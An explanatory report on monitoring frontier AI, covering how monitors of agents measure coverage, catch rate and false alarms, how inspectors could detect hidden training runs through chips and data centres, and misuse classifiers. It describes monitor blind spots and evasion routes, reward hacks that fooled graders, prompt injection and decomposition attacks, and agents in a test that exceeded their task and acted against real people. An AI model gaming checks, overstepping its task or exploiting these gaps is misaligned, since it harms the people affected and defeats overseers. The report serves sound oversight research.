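# Monitoring the training and use of frontier AI models: costs, scope and limits

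## What monitoring involves and how to judge a monitor

Monitoring a frontier AI model means watching how its developer trains it and how people and companies use it, to catch dangerous behaviour, misuse or a forbidden training run in time to act. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some monitoring can happen outside these companies. For example, a government can check whether someone is training a very large model by looking for the chips and electricity this requires. Most monitoring happens inside the companies, where a *monitor*, often itself an AI model, reviews what another model does and flags anything that looks dangerous.

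AI agents have made monitoring more urgent and greatly increased the amount needed. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, running commands, browsing the web and calling other programs. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). No human staff could read everything those agents do, so machines do most of the reading.

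Definitions of "monitoring" vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) restricts the term to information that organisations collect after deployment, but notes that other authors also use it for tracking a model's performance during training and observing the model in tests before release. The wider definition has become more useful. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, explains that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the model.

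### The stages of a model's life

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called *weights*, until it has learned the patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Any computation that produces or improves a model's weights is a *training run*. The model takes no actions in the world during pre-training, so an observer has little behaviour to monitor, but can watch the chips, their power use, the training data and the developer's logs. Outsiders may be able to observe the chips and power use, but they can see the logs only if the developer shares them.

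During *reinforcement learning*, the model begins to show behaviour that a monitor can check. It attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and an algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The model can also score well by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test, which is called reward hacking. Training then strengthens the habit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of reinforcement learning on known reward hacks and reliably detected about 90% of them. In one hack that the monitoring missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading it accepted the answer. Charnock and colleagues argue that leaving flags unreviewed may be particularly damaging at this stage, because the bad behaviour can pass into the weights and into later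 training data.

Testing overlaps with training. Developers and outside evaluators give the model tasks that reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. Tests can themselves cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of tests among the changes the institute made before resuming them.

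*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models for its own purposes, often before release. Internal agents may run with fewer restrictions than the public product and may have access to model weights, production code and training systems. The company can record nearly everything they do, but outsiders see very little of it. *External deployment* makes the model available to customers or the public, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the most visible kind. A company that serves the model from its own computers can read the requests and answers, and must decide how much of its customers' text to read. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can no longer read all of these exchanges, because people can run the model wherever they like.

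### The signals a monitor can read

Once a model is acting, the most basic evidence available to a monitor is the requests the model receives, the text it returns and the actions it takes, such as commands and calls to other programs. Actions are useful to monitor because a model generally has to act at some point to cause harm, but a single action can look innocent to anyone who does not know its purpose. Ordinary security tools that monitor network traffic provide a further check.

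The *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer, can show why a model took an action. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that access to this reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. The reasoning is still an incomplete record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that monitors that read it miss some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile.

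As a model processes text, it computes internal numbers at each step, called *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

A monitor's instructions can matter as much as the signal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. Some transcripts contained a *decomposition attack*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Others contained a *prompt injection*, in which an email or web page carries a hidden instruction that the agent obeys. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks in it. It separated harmful from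 harmless transcripts well on decomposition attacks but scored only 0.52 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on prompt injection. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the agent's current action instead, the prompt injection score rose to 0.985, with almost no loss on decomposition attacks.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

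### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can hold back an agent's chosen action until it passes a check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls this a core approach to overseeing agents. The check does not have to involve an AI model. Google has described software that compares each proposed action with fixed rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

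A monitor can also read the record after the fact. This does not delay the agent, and it allows a slower, stronger model to review the whole session. It cannot undo what has already happened, such as data being sent outside the company, but it can still help stop a second attempt, fix the weakness the agent used or remove a bad batch of examples from training. Companies can use both live and after-the-fact monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a live pipeline for internal coding agents alongside an offline channel in which one of the most capable models reads the records.

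When a monitor blocks actions, every false alarm interrupts harmless work. If a person has to clear the alarm, the agent sits idle until they do. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a strong motive to remove such pauses.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as reducing the likelihood or severity of harm to an acceptable level. A monitor's flag does neither unless somebody or something responds to it. The flag has to get through any automatic filter that follows and reach a person or program with the power to intervene before the damage is complete. Charnock and colleagues point out that later filters can discard a correct flag, and that much monitoring runs with a delay, so the harm may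 be over before anyone looks.

Pramod and colleagues measured whether monitors raise flags at the right time. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts an email meant to trick people into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It then receives the passwords, logs in, and at message 68 sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late. The researchers therefore credited a monitor only if its first flag fell inside the *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful up to the action that completes the goal.

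By that standard the monitors did much worse. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most of them caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks, but they placed the first flag inside the window in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all of the shortfall came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag can still help if a reviewer can keep watching, so these low figures matter most for monitors that block automatically. The window's boundaries are also uncertain. When two different AI models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. For prompt injection the window had a median length of two messages, which is too short for a human reviewer to step in, so an automatic block is the only realistic way to prevent the harm.

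### Coverage, catch rate and false positives

Three numbers describe how well a monitor performs. *Coverage* is the share of activity that the monitor examines. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful activity, among what it examines, that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless activity that it flags. A monitor can do well on one measure and badly on another, so *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test a developer's claims about coverage separately from its claims about detection. It also proposes that they test whether the monitor itself deserves trust, since developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

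A monitor that covers 90% of activity and catches 80% of the harm within it would flag 72% of all harm if harm were spread evenly, but it may not be. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a design in which one monitor covers almost all internal coding traffic, and most of the rest runs in custom-built or local setups. Even 99% coverage is weak evidence of safety if the most dangerous work happens in the other 1%.

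Catch rates are harder to measure, because nobody can count the harmful sessions that a monitor missed in real use. Developers instead test monitors on invented examples of misbehaviour, and the result depends heavily on who invents them. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method that generated them.

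A monitor's false positive rate depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have begun to comply. Even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong, but a company looking for malicious users might still want to see those conversations.

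The false-alarm rate a company can tolerate also depends on volume. A limit of 10% is workable in a benchmark, but on 10 million sessions a day it would allow a million false alarms. Small test sets cannot measure the low rates needed at that scale. The decomposition set contained 583 harmless transcripts, so a single false flag gives a rate of about 0.17%.

### A worked example with two monitors

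Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A cheap monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads every session. It flags about 10,080 sessions, of which 80 are harmful, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, a day's flags take 840 hours, or an eight-hour day for 105 people.

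The company now adds a stronger monitor that reads only the flagged sessions. It keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, which leaves 72 real flags and about 100 false ones. Two people can review those 172 flags in a day, with about 14 hours of work between them, and about two in five of the flags are real. However, the stronger monitor dismisses eight harmful sessions that the cheap monitor caught, so the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 72%.

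Monitoring also uses computation. Suppose the weaker monitor uses 1% as much computation as the agents, and the strong monitor uses 50% as much as each session it reads. Because the strong monitor reads only about one session in a thousand, it adds 0.05%, for a total of about 1.05%. Running it on every session would add 50%. This difference explains why developers, including OpenAI with its layered monitoring, tend to apply weaker monitors broadly and keep the strong ones for activity that looks risky.

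The company can also catch some of the harmful sessions it would otherwise miss by setting the cheap monitor to flag more sessions. Suppose the cheap monitor then catches 95% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones, while the strong monitor performs as before.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | Reviews a day | Hours of review | Computation, as a share of the agents' own |
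|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 80 | 10,080 | 840 | 1% |
| Cheap monitor, then strong monitor | 72 | 172 | 14 | 1.05% |
| More suspicious cheap monitor, then strong monitor | about 86 | about 1,090 | about 90 | 1.5% |

The number of harmful sessions missed each day falls from 28 to about 14, while the hours of review rise more than sixfold. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed session can do, which could range from a rude message to the theft of a model's weights. A company can also give the monitor more computation for each session it reads. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors of a strong agent detected more when they were allowed to reason for longer, and that the gain was steeper when they could read the agent's chain of thought.

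The volumes in this invented example are close to real ones. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 7 to 14 million transcripts a day. After automatic filtering and summarising, Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week, far fewer than the 1,200 or so that the example's two-monitor arrangement would send them. OpenAI's published figures imply that it escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review, which would mean 100 to 1,000 a day if there were 10 million sessions a day.

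Anthropic's monitoring depends almost entirely on the steps between the flag and the human reader, which set aside about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags. If those steps are accurate, 50 readings a week may be enough. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates its filters without checking how many real cases the new version loses. A published catch rate for the first monitor alone can therefore overstate how much harm reaches a human reader.

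### What a monitor has to show

Developers use measurements of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If the argument relies on a monitor, the developer has to show what the monitor covers, how much it catches and what happens after it flags something.

The same four questions apply to an inspector counting chips in a data centre and to a program reading an agent's reasoning. What does the monitoring cover? How much money, computation and people's time does it require? Whose privacy or secrets does it expose? And what does it miss?

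## Detecting large training runs from outside, through chips and data centres

Without a developer's logs, outsiders can monitor pre-training only through the chips and power it uses. A government could track these to check that companies obey a limit on training, and rival states could do the same to check on each other.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, compared monitoring AI training to nuclear inspection in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how countries use them under a 1970 treaty. Training a harmless model and training a dangerous one also take the same hardware and look alike from outside. Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to distinguish the two kinds of training, and later proposals still draw on it.

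According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, inspectors must check that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and that nobody is using chips without declaring it. Someone can cheat by evading either check, so a scheme is about as strong as the weaker one.

### Estimating the size of a run

Proposed agreements, like some existing laws, set limits on training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For most language models a simple formula gives the total for pre-training:

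FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

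An outsider may know neither number, but can work out an upper limit on the run's total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time they ran. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that, the example run needs about 10,400 H100s for 100 days, drawing roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of power.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a limit. Depending on the proposal, outright bans begin at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The example run would exceed the two lower limits but fall far below the highest. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 H100s for 100 days, and these would fit in a few shipping containers. The choice of limit therefore determines whether inspectors have to look for industrial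 sites or much smaller installations.

### How Shavit's design works

Shavit assumes that a developer is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would itself count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a slice of the weights, which changes at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pause at random moments and save a snapshot of that slice to the developer's own storage. The firmware also computes a *hash* of the slice, a short digital fingerprint that other data could not practically match, and keeps it on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when a snapshot was due could swap in false weights just beforehand. In Shavit's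 calculations, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. But most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip, so Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample in person. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly resold it, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want inspectors inside the data centre could send the servers to a neutral site.

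Inspectors cannot tell from a hash alone how the weights were produced, so the developer must keep a *training transcript* of every run, which records the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings, the random seed and a series of saved copies of the whole model. Repeating the run would cost as much as the original, so the inspectors check only a few segments. For each segment, they start from one saved copy, train on the recorded data and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. It will not match exactly because small hardware variations make every run slightly different. Once the inspectors trust the transcript, they can use it to determine how much computation the run used, what data went into it and how the finished model scores on tests.

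This is the least secure part of the design. It adapts *proof of learning*, a method that other researchers published in 2021 to settle who had trained a model, and later papers showed how to forge records that pass its checks. Shavit's inspectors face a harder problem, because the developer holds the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Nobody had a provably secure method when Shavit wrote. Shavit would require the developer to hand over its transcript without knowing which tests will follow, and inspectors could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

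Finally, the inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of every AI chip, starting at the factory and updated at each sale. This is practical because the industry is concentrated in a few companies. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

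Older chips are a problem, since hundreds of thousands were already in use in 2023 and many lacked the necessary security features. Some owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The guarantee covers only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor, though governments could press owners to include more over time.

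### How many chips inspectors must examine

Suppose a company owns N chips and has used k of them in a hidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the run with probability 1−k/N, and an inspector who picks n chips misses it every time with probability (1−k/N)^n. The chance of finding at least one of the chips involved is therefore

1−(1−k/N)^n

If a training run used 1% of the chips, 300 random chip inspections have about a 95% chance of finding it (1−0.99^300). That chance depends only on the share of chips used, so 300 inspections are enough whether the run used 100 chips out of 10,000 or 10,000 out of a million. Reaching the same probability takes 29 inspections if the run used 10% of the chips and about 3,000 if it used 0.1%.

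Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that were used in the hidden run but took no snapshot during it, since inspecting them would not reveal the run. If chips take one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% will have taken one within 30 days, and the number of inspections in the 1% case rises from 299 to 314. Snapshots taken before the run crossed the legal limit are not incriminating either, so Shavit claims reliable detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit that inspectors use. Inspectors can allow for this by halving the limit they use.

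Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a 10^25 FLOP training run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the same chance of detection would require about 470 inspectors.

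The number of chips inspectors would have to examine grows quickly as the size limit on training runs falls. They would have to examine 2.4 million chips a year to find a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among 10 million H100s.

All these figures depend on the directory being complete. No number of inspections will find a hidden run that uses unlisted chips.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

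Satellites can find large sites mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. In one open-source project, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The evidence for a cut-off near 10 MW comes from this project alone, and intelligence agencies may do better.

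Electricity records can also help identify data centres, if the utility cooperates. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. Inspectors could plausibly visit all those above 10 MW.

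Sales records and company documents reveal more. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, nearly a hundred times what the example run needs. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They conclude that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if someone is deliberately hiding them, and that this part of any agreement is likely to fail first.

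If every new chip goes into the directory, however, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. They think whistleblowers could help expose any that tracking misses. Baker and colleagues add ordinary intelligence work and interviews with staff. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

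### Telling training from ordinary use

Most AI chips spend some of their time on *inference*, running a finished model to answer requests. An agreement that limits training would cost far less if inference could continue. But training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors need another way to tell them apart.

Training a model requires much more communication between chips than serving it does. Thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange large updates to the weights, while a few dozen to a few hundred can serve a model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The slow connections would probably block some permitted services, such as image or video generation,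 and developers could get around the restriction with new training methods that need less communication.

A monitor can also look for training in the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured this current with a coil around the supply cable. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, fitted a statistical model to the idling and inference alone, and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

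Scher and Thiergart had doubted that such measurements would work against a determined state, which could accept a 20% slowdown to make training look like inference. Kimpson's results weaken that objection but don't remove it, because a state could try many more than five disguises. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although 8.8 hours is too short to establish the rate.

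The monitor also depends on the initial recording containing only permitted work. When the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could afterwards miss hidden training. Scher and Thiergart's suggestion for power measurements would help here, because an inspector would read the code during the initial recording and afterwards check only the power.

A third place to look is the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic through this connection without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors can check the operator's declarations against the recording, though the recording alone does not show whether the work was legal.

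Some recent proposals rely more on companies' reports of their own computing than on sensors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies report how much computation goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database that records the chip-hours of every job. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%.

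A 6% error may be acceptable if the aim is to slow a whole company's research, but it is large enough to hide a frontier training run. For a company with a million H100s, that is 60,000 chips, which could complete the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days.

### Hardware, cryptography and years to readiness

Chips could also log their own activity. Many already have secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that they run only approved system software, and an agreement could require that software to include logging. The two sides would then have to trust each other's chip designers, who could build in a secret way to switch the logging off. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of this approach.

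Scher and Thiergart therefore see more near-term promise in a separate security processor, which is simpler to design and easier for both sides to examine. Engineers would seal it in a box with the AI chip, and the box would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could log the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop the devices and another year to mass-produce them and fit them to existing chips. The design belongs to a family called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs.

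In principle, cryptography could remove the need to trust any device. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Shavit found such proofs far too slow for the long sequences of updates that train a model with billions of parameters, and therefore proposed re-running segments of the training as the main check. The proofs can handle small steps, such as confirming how far apart two saved copies of the weights are.

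The estimates below are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024. The third column gives their judgement of how feasible each method is.

| Method | Time to readiness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, with inspectors counting chips | under 1 year | high |
| Satellite images | under 1 year | high |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | under 1 year | high |
| Seals and packaging that reveal tampering | 1–5 years | high |
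| Locating chips by the timing of their signals | 2–4 years | high |
| Chips that can run models but hardly train them | 1–4 years | medium |
| Re-running parts of declared training runs | 1–5 years | medium |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | medium |

Two years later the technical tools are still not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a blog post by David (in Somerville). David expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A shutdown would cut off everyone who uses the models, so most of the benefit of better tools is that they would make an agreement less disruptive. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also report that the methods vary in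 maturity, and call for research on them that both countries can trust.

Nobody has measured what a full scheme would cost. Shavit identifies three sources of ongoing overhead for developers: pausing while chips take snapshots, storing copies of the model that may take up terabytes each, and re-running segments of training. All three grow roughly in line with the amount of training. Shavit does not estimate the total, but warns that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

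### Splitting a run into pieces

A developer could try to stay under the limit by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights produced by a known generator and a short seed, so that inspectors can check the starting weights and detect a run that began with partly trained ones. For this rule to work, developers would have to report legitimate further training of an existing model as a continuation of the original run.

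Spreading a training run over more time does little to help a developer avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer leaves inspectors fewer chips to find but gives them more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

Several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to a training run, perhaps because their government ordered them to. Inspectors who audited only one of the companies would probably find nothing. They could instead sample from all the world's chips as a single pool, but Shavit expects this to be practical only for the largest runs.

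Dividing the run among many small data centres is a greater threat. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Shavit's sampling would still work, because it selects chips rather than buildings, but only if the chips are in the directory. Gaming chips would also escape it. They communicate much more slowly, at 64 gigabytes a second for one popular chip against 900 for the H100, but researchers have shown that large-scale training on them may be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive.

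Someone could also cheat by combining a small violation on declared chips with another on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a safety margin, for instance by setting the limit for each group of chips at half the overall limit.

### More efficient algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If they cut the requirement tenfold, the example run would need about 1,040 H100s instead of 10,400. For a company with a million chips, the number of inspections needed would rise from 300 to about 3,000. A hidden site running the smaller number of chips would draw only about 1 MW, well below the level at which satellites reliably find data centres.

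Governments can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but then they have to watch more companies and smaller sites. Shavit replies that the most worrying models are probably those at the frontier, with abilities nobody has seen before, and that developers will continue to train them with as much computation as they can afford. On that view, it matters less if models with older abilities can eventually be trained with too little computation for monitoring to detect.

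Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. If this work took too long, states could also restrict chip production or expensive research on algorithms, though with considerable drawbacks.

Restrictions on research would need verification too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors check training runs on monitored chips for forbidden new methods, but notes that a state could still develop such methods in small secret data centres and use them there. Hidden chips can also help produce better algorithms, which in turn make hidden chips more useful.

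### Reinforcement learning

The formula of six operations per parameter per token applies to pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, the same as when it answers a customer. It is then trained on some of those attempts. If it generates ten tokens for each one it is trained on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six, so about 77% of the computation is inference. Inference's share of chip time is probably larger, since chips tend to run below full speed when they generate text.

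A developer could therefore declare most of a reinforcement learning run as ordinary use and carry out the updates on a small group of chips. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and acknowledge that later agreements may have to cover inference and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's safeguards. To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data and settings before a run begins, by having the chips store a hash of them. In reinforcement learning, much of the data doesn't exist at that point because the model produces it during training. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the safeguard to such data. The developer can still save every attempt and hand over the complete transcript afterwards, so that inspectors can re-run segments of it. But this approach protects less well against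 a forged transcript and requires more careful record-keeping.

A stricter solution is to allow only inference from approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes how inspectors could enforce this by recomputing a sample of a data centre's outputs or asking for zero-knowledge proofs, while also accounting for any undeclared computation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights with each update, so the outputs would soon stop matching those of the approved model, and inspectors could detect the mismatch without having to recognise reinforcement learning itself.

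This approach requires all training on the monitored chips to stop. Lui warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is harder but would let some training continue.

### What inspectors would learn about trade secrets

A complete training transcript contains the data, settings and weights, which are nearly everything a competitor would want. Few companies would show it to a foreign inspector, and Scher and Thiergart expect that some governments may come to guard such information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

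Shavit's design lets inspectors check the transcript without seeing it. The developer first gives them only hashes, which prevent it from changing the transcript later but don't reveal the contents. The inspectors choose which segments to check. The developer then loads those segments into a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which both sides have examined. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, re-runs the segments, tests whether the run obeyed the rules and reports only whether it passed. The inspectors learn which chips the developer owns and how many runs it has reported. They may also learn how far apart the saved copies of the weights are, which helps them choose segments.

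Building a cluster that both the United States and China would trust may be the hardest part, because each would need to be sure the other had not hidden a transmitter or altered a chip. Baker and colleagues discuss an alternative called Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. UK AISI has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

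Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare a model to pass. But if the questions are hidden, the developer cannot tell whether they are designed to extract more information than they should. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the result to a pass or a fail, which leaves little room to extract anything else.

Even a list of data centres is sensitive, since an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Measuring electrical current and limiting communication reveal much less than a training transcript, but they also give inspectors less evidence. These methods may show that chips are not training a model, but they don't show what data went into a permitted run. Inspectors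 could learn that without new technology by reading the developer's code and records, but developers are least likely to grant this kind of access.

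## Watching public use of models for dangerous requests

A company that serves its own model can read customers' requests and the model's answers, unlike outside inspectors. Monitoring them is still difficult because there is so much text and many dangerous requests look like legitimate ones.

Providers worry most about help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

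Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, then add separate programs called *classifiers*. One classifier checks the request before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Afterwards, slower programs review whole conversations and look for patterns in an account's activity. Depending on the results, the provider can block a single answer, pass the request to a weaker model, ban the account or ask human investigators to review it.

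### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial training examples, so it can change the limits by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifiers.

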